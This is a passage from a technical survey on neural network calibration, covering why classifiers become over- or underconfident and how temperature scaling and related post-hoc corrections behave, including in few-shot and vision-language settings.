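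Confidence rises when any margin grows. Early in training, the NLL falls largely because the network classifies more training images correctly. Once it classifies them all correctly, the NLL falls only as the margins widen, so weights and margins can keep growing after the training error reaches zero.

Wider margins also make the wrong predictions on test images more confident. Suppose a two-class classifier is right on every training image and on 80% of test images, always with the same margin. Its NLL per image is then as follows.

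| Margin | Confidence | Training NLL | Test NLL | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.20 | 20% |

The test NLL is lowest when the confidence equals the test accuracy of 0.80, but training continues past this point because the training NLL is still falling. At a margin of 6, the classifier is almost perfectly calibrated on its training images because it labels them all correctly with near certainty. It is badly overconfident on the test images because its accuracy is lower on them. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) describes the same contrast for a linear classifier with many features. Training separates the two classes' logits on the training data until no errors remain, but the logits on new data still overlap.

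Guo and colleagues observed this divergence while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. They reduced the learning rate tenfold after 250 passes through the training data, and both the test error and the test NLL dropped immediately. During the rest of training, the test NLL rose again while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They call this overfitting to the NLL without overfitting to the classification error. In the two-class example, an error of 29% with a margin of 3 gives a test NLL of 0.92, and an error of 27% with a margin of 4 gives 1.10. The NLL rises because the larger margin adds more loss on the remaining mistakes than is removed by correcting the others.

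They also computed, throughout training, the temperature that would best correct the network's probabilities. It rose steadily, as one would expect if the logits were growing too large. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) cites a similar observation, from work on the LogitNorm method, that logits became much larger as training accuracy improved.

The gap between the two largest logits can become very large. *ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to protect classifiers from being copied, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10 and a median gap of 14.4. A misclassified example with that gap would add at least 14.4 to the NLL, compared with 2.3 for a uniform guess among ten classes. These figures don't measure how much the confidence exceeds the accuracy.

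This mechanism fits three of the four experiments well. Deeper and wider networks can fit the training images more completely, and weaker weight decay allows larger weights. It's less clear why batch normalisation should matter, and Guo and colleagues say its effect is hard to pinpoint. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis by Bai and colleagues showing that having more weights than the data require is not the only cause of overconfidence.

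### Whether newer and larger networks are worse calibrated

If the trend of 2017 had continued, the larger and more accurate networks of later years would be even more overconfident. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* on 180 image classifiers from 16 families, each made up of networks of the same design in different sizes. Most of the networks had been pretrained on a large collection of images and then trained further on ImageNet. They measured ECE on 40,000 ImageNet validation images with 100 equal-mass bins, and also on 78 datasets with altered or unusual images.

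The best-calibrated families were Vision Transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, neither of which relies on convolutions. A ViT cuts an image into patches and processes them with the transformer design that language models use. BiT, a family of large ResNets, was also more accurate and better calibrated than the ImageNet networks Guo and colleagues tested. These results contradict the idea that more accurate networks are generally worse calibrated.

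Within most families, however, larger networks had a slightly higher ECE. A large ViT had a lower classification error than a small one (11.8% versus 19.4%) but a higher ECE (1.7% versus 1.0%). With 400 images per bin, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE of roughly 1%, so the small ViT may have had almost no real calibration error. The increase in ECE is probably real, because chance adds less to the ECE of a more accurate classifier.

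The evidence is weaker for BiT. Minderer and colleagues used a temperature to correct each network's average over- or underconfidence, then found an almost linear relation between error and ECE. But whether more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins used to compute ECE.

The differences within families also mattered little in a simulated decision. Minderer and colleagues assumed that a user can reject uncertain predictions for a fixed penalty, for example by having a doctor review a scan instead. They compared two BiT networks, one with an error 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty as long as the user rejected at most 70% of predictions.

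Pretraining on more images improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. For one BiT network, the ECE after temperature correction was 1.85% with 1.3 million pretraining images, 1.82% with 12.8 million and 1.85% with 300 million. Longer pretraining reduced a larger BiT network's error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture was a major cause of the differences between families, since neither size nor pretraining could explain them.

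The effect of size reversed on images unlike the training data. Blurring, compressing or otherwise corrupting the ImageNet images raised both error and ECE, but in most families calibration deteriorated more slowly in larger networks. At high levels of corruption, larger networks were better calibrated than smaller ones. Calibration also deteriorated more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in other families.

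Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet classifiers. Their calibration score is the geometric mean of ECE and an error averaged over all classes, so its values are much smaller than ordinary ECEs. The average score was 0.0048 for convolutional networks and 0.0046 for transformers of similar size, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet reduced these averages to 0.0026 and 0.0027, respectively.

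The two studies may disagree about pretraining data because Minderer and colleagues compared models within one family and corrected the average confidence first. More data could improve that average without changing the miscalibration that remains after the correction. Hesse and colleagues excluded convolutional designs from before 2020, including the ResNets that Minderer and colleagues found to be worse calibrated than ViT. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) used a measure that needs no bins and also found a ViT better calibrated than a ResNet on ImageNet. Transformers may therefore be better calibrated partly because they are trained with newer methods.

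Neither large study supports a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Hesse and colleagues report a negative correlation between accuracy and calibration error, although they do not list it among the statistically significant ones.

### Underconfident classifiers

Some newer classifiers tend to be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which it compared with three established networks (a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer). On ImageNet, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while the ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 77%.

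Label smoothing is one possible cause of underconfidence. It replaces the training label, which gives the true class a probability of one, with a softer target. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.90, which corresponds to a logit margin of about 9.1, and wider margins increase it. Training therefore no longer pushes the margin to grow without limit, but a network that fits these targets will be underconfident on easy images that it almost always classifies correctly.

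Minderer and colleagues found strong underconfidence in only one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only one trained with label smoothing. They then trained similar networks with different amounts of smoothing and confirmed that more smoothing lowers confidence. The amount that gave the best ECE depended on how heavily they corrupted the test images.

Mixing images can have a similar effect. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so a blend's target might be 0.7 for one class and 0.3 for another. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) notes that such training tends to make predictions underconfident. Such training can still improve the NLL. *TreemapMix* (2026) trained ViTs of four sizes on ImageNet for 110 passes through the data. Without augmentation, the test NLL stayed between 1.12 and 1.15 at every size. When training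 combined Mixup with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, the NLL fell from 1.02 for the smallest network to 0.81 for the largest. The NLL also depends on accuracy, so these figures do not isolate calibration, but they show that larger networks do not always have a worse NLL.

Hekler and colleagues did not determine which cause applies to their three newer networks, which differ from the older ones in architecture, pretraining data and augmentation. They studied only six networks, too few to establish a general trend for recent classifiers.

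Underconfidence can make a network look unusually robust. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of test images, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the three newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. Accuracy usually falls faster than confidence on unfamiliar images, which brings an underconfident network closer to calibration and moves an overconfident one further away. Minderer and colleagues had observed the same pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent and warned that such networks are not better calibrated in general.

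The results also changed when Hekler and colleagues trained four of the designs further on four medical image datasets, which ranged from 780 breast ultrasound images to about 109,000 retinal scans. On all four datasets, the convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers, even though ConvNeXt had one of the worst ECEs on ImageNet. Calibration on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to calibration on a smaller, specialised dataset.

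### Language models before and after post-training

In language models, calibration depends strongly on the stage of training. Base models are trained only to predict text, by minimising the NLL, and post-training turns them into assistants. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at all sizes, while post-trained ones were typically overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics problems were underconfident. In one family, a model trained on example answers with the NLL was better calibrated than one that also went through Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred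 answer in each pair. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, measured confidence by the average probability of the words in an answer. On trivia questions, three post-trained models had ECEs of 17 to 34%, but the ECEs were 3 to 11% when the probabilities for the same answers came from the corresponding base models. One cause, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), is that the reward models used in post-training often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that post-training can harm calibration even when it improves accuracy.

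### What still holds from the 2017 account

The mechanism that Guo and colleagues described still applies to networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly and have little to limit their logits. Modern networks can be overconfident or underconfident depending on the training method, so the broader claim that they are overconfident does not hold in general. Network size has a small effect on calibration within most families and does not explain the differences between families.

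A last layer trained on a few support images almost always meets the conditions for this mechanism. With more features than images, it can usually classify every support image correctly, and then only weight decay limits its logits. Suppose the five support images of a 5-way 1-shot task have mutually perpendicular feature vectors of length one. Minimising the summed NLL plus the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2$ gives the confidences below. The last column is for a query image whose feature vector has a dot product of 0.5 with that of its own class's support image and 0 with the others.

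| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Confidence on support images | Confidence on the query image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Changing $\lambda$ multiplies all the weights by the same number, so the three classifiers predict the same class for every query and have the same accuracy. Their confidences are very different, and the five support labels can't show which classifier is best calibrated. The original network's calibration on its base classes doesn't show this either. For example, *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the image-and-text model CLIP, after tuning on base classes, can be underconfident on those classes but overconfident on new ones.

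## Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a single positive number $T$, the temperature. This corrects the network's confidence if its logits are all too large by roughly the same factor. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a 1958 paper by the statistician D. R. Cox, who used such a factor to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated. Guo and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as a correction for deep networks, and it became the most popular one.

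### The procedure

1. Train the network and freeze all its weights.
2. Run it on held-out labelled images and store their logits.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on the held-out labels when it divides every logit.
4. Divide the logits of each new image by this $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_T(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above one softens the probabilities, and a temperature below one sharpens them. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a top probability of 0.87 at $T=1$ and 0.67 at $T=2$. As $T$ grows, all $K$ probabilities approach $1/K$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top probability approaches one. Temperature does not change the order of the classes, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

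Since each logit is a product $w_k^\top x$, dividing the logits by $T$ is the same as dividing all last-layer weights by $T$. Users who have only a model's probabilities can apply the same formula to the logarithms of those probabilities, and Mattei and Loureiro show that this gives the same result.

Minimising the same loss a second time helps because the network misclassifies some of the held-out images, and the temperature, as a single parameter, is unlikely to overfit them. For the two-class classifier in the previous section, with a margin of 6 and an accuracy of 80%, the best temperature is 4.3. It lowers the confidence to 0.80 and the test NLL from 1.20 to 0.50.

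### How the labels determine the temperature

The derivation is simpler in terms of the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$. Let $z_{ik}$ be the logit of class $k$ for held-out image $i$, and $y_i$ the image's true class. The average NLL is

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i y_i}\Bigr]$$

and its derivative is

$$L'(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_\beta(k \mid x_i)\, z_{ik} - z_{i y_i}\Bigr].$$

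The inner sum is the expected logit, the mean of an image's logits weighted by the predicted probabilities. The derivative is zero when the average expected logit equals the average logit of the true class. If the average expected logit is higher, the classifier puts too much probability on classes with large logits, and the temperature has to rise.

The second derivative of $L$ is the average variance of the logits under the predicted probabilities. A variance is never negative, so $L$ is convex in $\beta$ and any local minimum is also global. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second.

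Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 held-out images the logits 4, 2 and 0 in some order. The true class has the largest logit for 60 images, the middle one for 30 and the smallest for 10. The average true-class logit is 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.

| Temperature | Probabilities | Expected logit | NLL per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 3.70 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 3.15 | 0.91 |
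| 2.4 | 0.62, 0.27, 0.12 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 2.64 | 0.93 |

The NLL is lowest at a temperature of 2.4, where the expected logit is also 3. The scaled probabilities are close to the true frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 but do not match them exactly, because a single temperature can't fit two independent frequencies.

Guo and colleagues also derive temperature scaling from the principle of maximum entropy. They choose the class probabilities for the held-out images that maximize total entropy, subject to the constraint that the average expected logit equals the average true-class logit. The solution is $e^{\beta z_{ik}}$ divided by its sum over the classes, which is temperature scaling. The method therefore uses only one average from the labels and otherwise leaves the predictions as uncertain as possible. In the example, the true frequencies also have an expected logit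 of 3, but their entropy is 0.898, below the 0.901 of the scaled probabilities.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, match a different average. They choose the temperature at which the mean confidence on the held-out images equals the accuracy. In the example, that temperature is 2.56, which lowers the mean confidence to exactly 0.60. On eight combinations of networks and image datasets, the two rules gave similar temperatures, such as 1.73 and 1.79 for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and ECEs within 0.5 percentage points of each other. Expectation consistency was never worse. Its advantage was clearer on artificial data whose labels did not follow a softmax or logistic formula, where the temperatures could differ by about 30%. Clarté and colleagues explain that minimising the NLL amounts to assuming that such a formula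 generated the labels.

Both rules fail if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out images. The NLL then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the scaling makes every prediction certain. A classifier with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 images. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below one or adding a small penalty to the fit.

### What a change of temperature does to the predictions

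Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature never increases the combined probability of a prediction's $m$ most likely classes, for any $m$, so the prediction's confidence can't rise and its entropy can't fall. They also recall that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the one closest to the original prediction in Kullback–Leibler divergence is a temperature-scaled version of it.

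These guarantees apply to each prediction separately, and averages over many images can behave differently. Suppose the logit for class A is 8 higher than the logit for class B on one image and 2 lower on another. Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 increases the average probability of A from 0.56 to 0.63, so the predicted class proportions become less even although both predictions become less certain. Something similar can happen when a language model writes text, because it applies the temperature to each word or word fragment in turn. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-step example in which a higher temperature makes the complete text more predictable.

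Their third result concerns corrections that replace the logits $z$ with $Az + b$, for some matrix $A$ and vector $b$. If such a correction leaves the predicted class unchanged for every possible $z$, it must have the form

$$A = \beta I + \mathbf{1}a^\top, \qquad b = c\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $a$ is any vector and $c$ any number. The terms with $a$ and $c$ add the same amount to every logit, which changes no probability, so only the factor $\beta$ matters. Temperature scaling is therefore the only linear correction that can never change a predicted class. A more flexible method has to be nonlinear in the logits or risk changing some predictions.

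None of these results guarantees calibrated probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro regard it as an open question why so simple a correction works so well.

### Other corrections fitted after training

Temperature scaling is a special case of Platt scaling, a 1999 method for two-class problems. Platt scaling turns a single score $z$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$ and fits $a$ and $b$ to held-out labels. Guo and colleagues extended it to many classes in two ways. Vector scaling fits a factor and an offset for each class, and matrix scaling fits a full matrix of factors and an offset for each class. With 100 classes, vector scaling fits 200 numbers and matrix scaling fits 10,100.

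Three older methods for two classes work on the probabilities instead:

- Histogram binning divides the predicted probabilities into bins and replaces each one with the share of held-out examples in its bin that belong to the class.
- Isotonic regression also fits a step function, but chooses the boundaries from the data and requires that the function never decreases.
- Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ) averages over many binning schemes, weighting each by its posterior probability. It is Bayesian about the bins and leaves the network's weights fixed.

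With more than two classes, these methods correct the probability of each class separately and then divide the results by their sum. For example, corrected probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *h-calibration* that this division can undo the calibration of the individual probabilities. The separate corrections can also change which class has the highest probability.

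### The comparison by Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues tested all these methods on 19 combinations of networks and datasets, 15 with images and four with text. They fitted each method on 872 to 25,000 held-out examples and measured ECE on separate test data with 15 equal-width bins. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic | BBQ |
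|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 5.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge | 4.36 | 4.77 | 3.56 |
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 4.12 |
| Car models, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | 1.74 | 4.29 | 1.84 |
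| Reuters news topics, text network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.97 |

They write that temperature scaling outperformed every other method on the image tasks, but it had the lowest ECE in only 10 of the 15 image combinations, and in none of the four text ones. Where another method was better on images, the difference was at most 0.6 percentage points, and usually below 0.3. Differences that small could be due to chance or to the choice of bins.

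The methods differ more clearly in accuracy and NLL. On ImageNet, histogram binning lowered the ResNet's ECE by about one point but raised its classification error from 22% to 48%. On the car images, it had the lowest ECE of all methods but raised the NLL from 0.55 to 0.80, whereas temperature scaling lowered it to 0.53. Temperature scaling improved the NLL in all 19 combinations, and none of the other three methods, histogram binning, isotonic regression and BBQ, had the lowest NLL in any of them.

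### Why one number did better than thousands

Temperature scaling and vector scaling are special cases of matrix scaling, so the best possible matrix is at least as good as the best temperature, but that matrix is difficult to find from limited data. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues had 5,000 held-out images to fit 10,100 parameters, and matrix scaling made the ResNet's calibration worse. For CIFAR-10, they had the same number of images but only 110 parameters to fit, and matrix scaling reduced the ECE from 4.6% to 1.0%.

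Guo and colleagues found that vector scaling's fitted factors were nearly the same for every class, which makes it almost equivalent to a single temperature. This, rather than overfitting, explains why vector scaling brought so little benefit. One would expect nearly equal factors if the main error came from weights that had all grown too large during training.

### Richer corrections with suitable penalties

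More recent work shows that extra parameters can help if the fit penalises them properly. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, first consider a classifier with a single softmax layer and features that follow a Gaussian distribution within each class. The exact correction is then generally a quadratic function of the logits. It is linear if all classes have the same covariance matrix, meaning that their features spread in the same way around different centres. Even the linear correction may require a full matrix, so a single temperature is too simple in general.

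Their method, structured matrix scaling, first applies temperature scaling and then corrects the scaled logits with

$$A = I + \mathrm{diag}(v) + R$$

and an offset vector $b$. Here $v$ adjusts each class separately, and $R$, which has zeros on its diagonal, lets the logit of one class influence another. The fit minimises the NLL plus separate penalties on $v$, $R$ and $b$. Each penalty grows with the number of parameters in its group and shrinks as the held-out set gets larger. With little data, the penalties keep all three near zero, which leaves plain temperature scaling. With more data, the method can learn corrections for particular classes.

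Berta and colleagues compared calibration methods on 1,365 combinations of models and data splits from 65 tabular datasets. Temperature scaling lowered the NLL by 0.015 on average and structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.021, while matrix scaling without penalties raised it by 0.064. Structured matrix scaling was the only method significantly better than all the others.

On image networks, the additional benefit was mostly small.

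| Dataset and network | Temperature | Structured matrix scaling | Matrix scaling without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | −0.149 | −0.155 | −0.146 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | −0.602 | −0.608 | +35.361 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-32 | −0.858 | −0.869 | +25.516 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | −0.134 | −0.273 | +8.204 |

For the deep networks on CIFAR-100, a single temperature achieved at least 94% of the reduction in test NLL that structured matrix scaling did. For the small LeNet it achieved only about half, so a single common factor described that network's errors less well.

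The study also found that Guo and colleagues' original code sometimes stopped before reaching the best temperature. On the tabular datasets, that code raised the average NLL by 0.028, whereas a more careful implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.015. The code has since been fixed, but earlier comparisons that used it may have underestimated how well temperature scaling works.

CalArena, a later benchmark by Berta and colleagues, compares correction methods by how much they improve the Brier score. A correction that uses only the classifier's probabilities can't improve how well they separate the classes, so any improvement must come from calibration. In 20 multiclass image experiments, structured matrix scaling beat close to 95% of the competing methods on average. Matrix scaling without penalties did little better than temperature scaling across the multiclass benchmarks. Binning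 methods did well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score. Berta and colleagues also developed structured matrix scaling, and they ran every method with fixed settings, which may disadvantage methods that need tuning.

### Errors that a temperature cannot correct

Temperature scaling applies a single temperature to every image, so it can't raise confidence on some images and lower it on others. For example, if half of the images have a two-class margin of 2 and the other half a margin of 4, changing the temperature either raises confidence on both halves or lowers it on both.

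| Margin | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after ($T = 1.45$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The first group was calibrated and becomes underconfident, while the second remains overconfident. The NLL falls from 0.39 to 0.36 because mistakes at a confidence of 0.98 had been penalized so heavily, but the ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.06. On Reuters, the ECE also rose, from 0.85% to 0.91%, while the NLL fell from 0.102 to 0.099. With an ECE that low, however, the increase may be due to chance.

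Temperature scaling also can't change the order in which a classifier ranks the classes for an image. If the classifier often ranks wolves above foxes as the second most likely class, but foxes are more common among those images, no temperature can correct this, though vector or matrix scaling could. Temperature scaling can't correct a wrong prediction either, although it can lower the confidence in it.

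### When new images differ from the held-out ones

A temperature that suits the held-out images may be wrong for new images from a different distribution. For example, if a classifier has a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.90 on held-out images, a temperature of 0.63 raises its confidence to 0.90. If blurring then lowers its accuracy to 0.75 without changing the margins, the corrected confidence of 0.90 is too high by 0.15, while the original 0.80 would be too high by 0.05.

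Hekler and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in EVA, one of the newer networks that were underconfident on ImageNet. At the two highest of five levels of image corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. On ordinary ImageNet images, temperature scaling worked well for the newer networks. It reduced the ECE of ConvNeXt from 9.4% to 1.6%, and that of the older ViT from 3.8% to 2.1%. A version of isotonic regression that preserves the predicted class had an even lower ECE on these images, but it also worsened EVA's calibration at the two highest levels of corruption.

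For overconfident networks, a temperature fitted on clean data may be too weak. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) fitted temperatures on clear satellite images and tested them on images with simulated clouds. At a medium level of cloud, one model's ECE was 40.0% before the correction and 40.3% after. At the highest level, the correction worsened the ECE but still improved the NLL, so whether it appears to help depends on the measure.

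Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied more realistic changes, such as new hospital scanners, patient populations and camera locations. Across eight classification tasks, they found a simple way to make the correction more robust. When fitting the temperature, they added photographs of textures, which belonged to none of the classes, to the held-out images. About one texture image for every ten held-out images usually worked well. Temperature scaling with these extra images gave the most consistent results on the changed data, and was at least as good as a more complex method designed for such changes.

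This is probably because images without a correct class lead to a higher temperature, which helps when accuracy falls faster than confidence. But that temperature can be too high when the data distribution has not changed. On several of the datasets, the texture images worsened calibration on test data from the original distribution, sometimes substantially.

The approach also did not carry over to ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks. With ensembles of three, adding texture images often made calibration worse on both the original and the changed data. Ordinary temperature scaling worked better for ensembles. Applying it to each network before averaging gave a lower ECE on the changed data, while applying it to the average gave a lower ECE on the original data for five of the eight tasks.

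## Why temperature scaling is hard to apply to new classes

Temperature scaling needs held-out labels, but a 1-shot task has only one labelled image per class, and the classifier needs it for learning.

The support images can't be used both to train the classifier and to fit the temperature. In the earlier 1-shot example with a weight decay of 0.1, the classifier labels all five support images correctly with a confidence of 0.79, so their NLL keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. Fitting the temperature on these images would therefore raise the confidence on the query image from 0.49 to 1, undoing the effect of the weight decay.

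### How many labels a temperature needs

In a 5-way 5-shot task, one could train on four images per class and hold out the fifth, which leaves five labels for fitting the temperature. Suppose the classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly, but is right 60% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other classes. The right temperature is 2, which lowers the confidence to 0.6. Minimizing NLL on the held-out labels picks the temperature that makes the confidence equal to the share of held-out predictions that are correct.

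With five labels, the share of correct predictions is exactly 0.6 only 35% of the time. All five predictions are correct 8% of the time, in which case the temperature goes to zero and every prediction becomes certain. At most one is correct 9% of the time, in which case the temperature grows without limit and every class gets a probability of 0.2.

| Held-out labels | Fitted temperature in about nine cases out of ten | Average gap between corrected confidence and true accuracy |
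|---|---|---|
| 5 | anywhere from zero to infinity | 0.16 |
| 25 | 1.4 to 3.1 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.7 to 2.4 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 0.01 |

Even five labels help on average here, because the uncorrected gap is 0.3. If the original confidence were 0.7, the gap would be only 0.1, and a temperature fitted on five labels would usually widen it. Halving the estimation error takes about four times as many labels. *NeuroPareto* (2026), an optimisation paper that uses temperature scaling as one component, cites this rate as a standard statistical result.

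Experiments differ on how many labels are enough to fit a temperature. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) reports that a temperature chosen on a small labelled set gave no better ECE than a temperature of one. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, fitted temperatures for 35 models that match images with text. The average ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 labelled images, even on tasks with 345 or 1,000 classes. However, a 5-way 5-shot task has only 25 labelled images, and the classifier needs all of them for training.

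### One temperature for many simulated tasks

Classes other than the new ones have plenty of labels, so one can use them to fit the temperature. One can draw simulated few-shot tasks from the validation classes, train a classifier on each task's support images, and fit a single temperature on the query images of all tasks together. This method relies on future tasks being similar to the simulated ones in difficulty, number of classes and number of labels per class.

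*Shallow Bayesian Meta Learning for Real-World Few-Shot Recognition* (2021) and *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood in Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (2023) both tune a temperature on validation data. The 2023 paper then measures ECE on 3,000 new 5-shot tasks. The ECE was 0.5% on bird species and 0.7% when the test classes came from a different dataset than the training classes. Values this small must come from pooling predictions across tasks.

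As with pooled ECE, errors in different tasks can cancel when one temperature is fitted to all of them. Suppose the classifier from the example above always has a confidence of 0.9, but its accuracy is 0.8 in half of the tasks and 0.4 in the other half. The best temperature is about 1.3 for the easy tasks and 3.7 for the hard ones. Fitting one temperature to all tasks gives 2, which makes the confidence 0.2 too low in the easy tasks and 0.2 too high in the hard ones.

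The best temperature varies in class-incremental learning, where a network learns new classes in successive batches. *DATS* (2025) computed the best temperature for each batch from its validation images and found that it fluctuated across the older batches and was lower for the most recent ones. *T-CIL* (2025) divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten batches and fitted a temperature on only the newest batch. As the network learned more batches, this temperature moved further from the best temperature for all classes. Part of this variation comes from the network forgetting older classes, which does not happen when a few-shot classifier keeps its feature extractor frozen.

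### Borrowing a temperature from the base classes

The simplest alternative is to fit the temperature on held-out images of the base classes and reuse it for the new ones. This works if the logits are too large or too small by about the same factor for both sets of classes. Most of the direct tests of this assumption use CLIP.

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts, trained on 400 million captioned images to produce feature vectors. It classifies an image by comparing its vector with those of texts such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class. The logits are the cosine similarities between the image and text vectors, multiplied by a constant, typically 100. Since CLIP can turn any class name into a vector, it can classify images without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with adjustable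 vectors and trains only these, usually on a few labelled images per base class.

For CLIP without prompt tuning, a temperature fitted on one set of classes works well on others. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that the best temperature for a given model was about the same on datasets with 10, 100, 397 and 1,000 classes, but differed between models, at about 1.55 for one and 1.35 for another. Tu and colleagues found that temperatures fitted on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 substantially reduced ECE on artistic renditions and sketches of ImageNet classes. Temperatures fitted on broad classes such as "bag" also worked on narrow ones such as "backpack", and vice versa, although temperatures fitted at the same level of detail worked somewhat better. Nobody had trained the models further on any of these classes, so none were base classes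 in the few-shot sense.

Prompt tuning creates such a difference. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a temperature carries over from base classes to new ones. The paper split each dataset into base and new classes and tuned prompts on 16 images per base class, using two methods, CoOp on 11 datasets and ProDA on ImageNet. The table gives the ECE in percent.

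| Method and test classes | Uncorrected | Temperature from base classes | Temperature from new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, base classes | 2.95 | 2.57 | 13.05 |
| CoOp, new classes | 13.84 | 12.95 | 7.56 |
| ProDA, base classes | 4.82 | 1.94 | not reported |
| ProDA, new classes | 1.59 | 3.90 | not reported |

A temperature fitted on the base classes reduced CoOp's calibration error on new classes by less than a point and more than doubled ProDA's. ProDA was underconfident on the base classes, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence and made it overconfident on the new classes, where it had needed almost no correction. A temperature fitted on the new classes roughly halved CoOp's error on them but made its calibration on the base classes much worse, so no single temperature worked well for both.

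A temperature borrowed from another dataset can also work poorly outside image classification. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) studied language models that detect harmful requests. For one model, a borrowed temperature lowered the ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while a temperature fitted on 100 labels from the target dataset lowered it to 19.9%.

### Opposite errors on base and new classes

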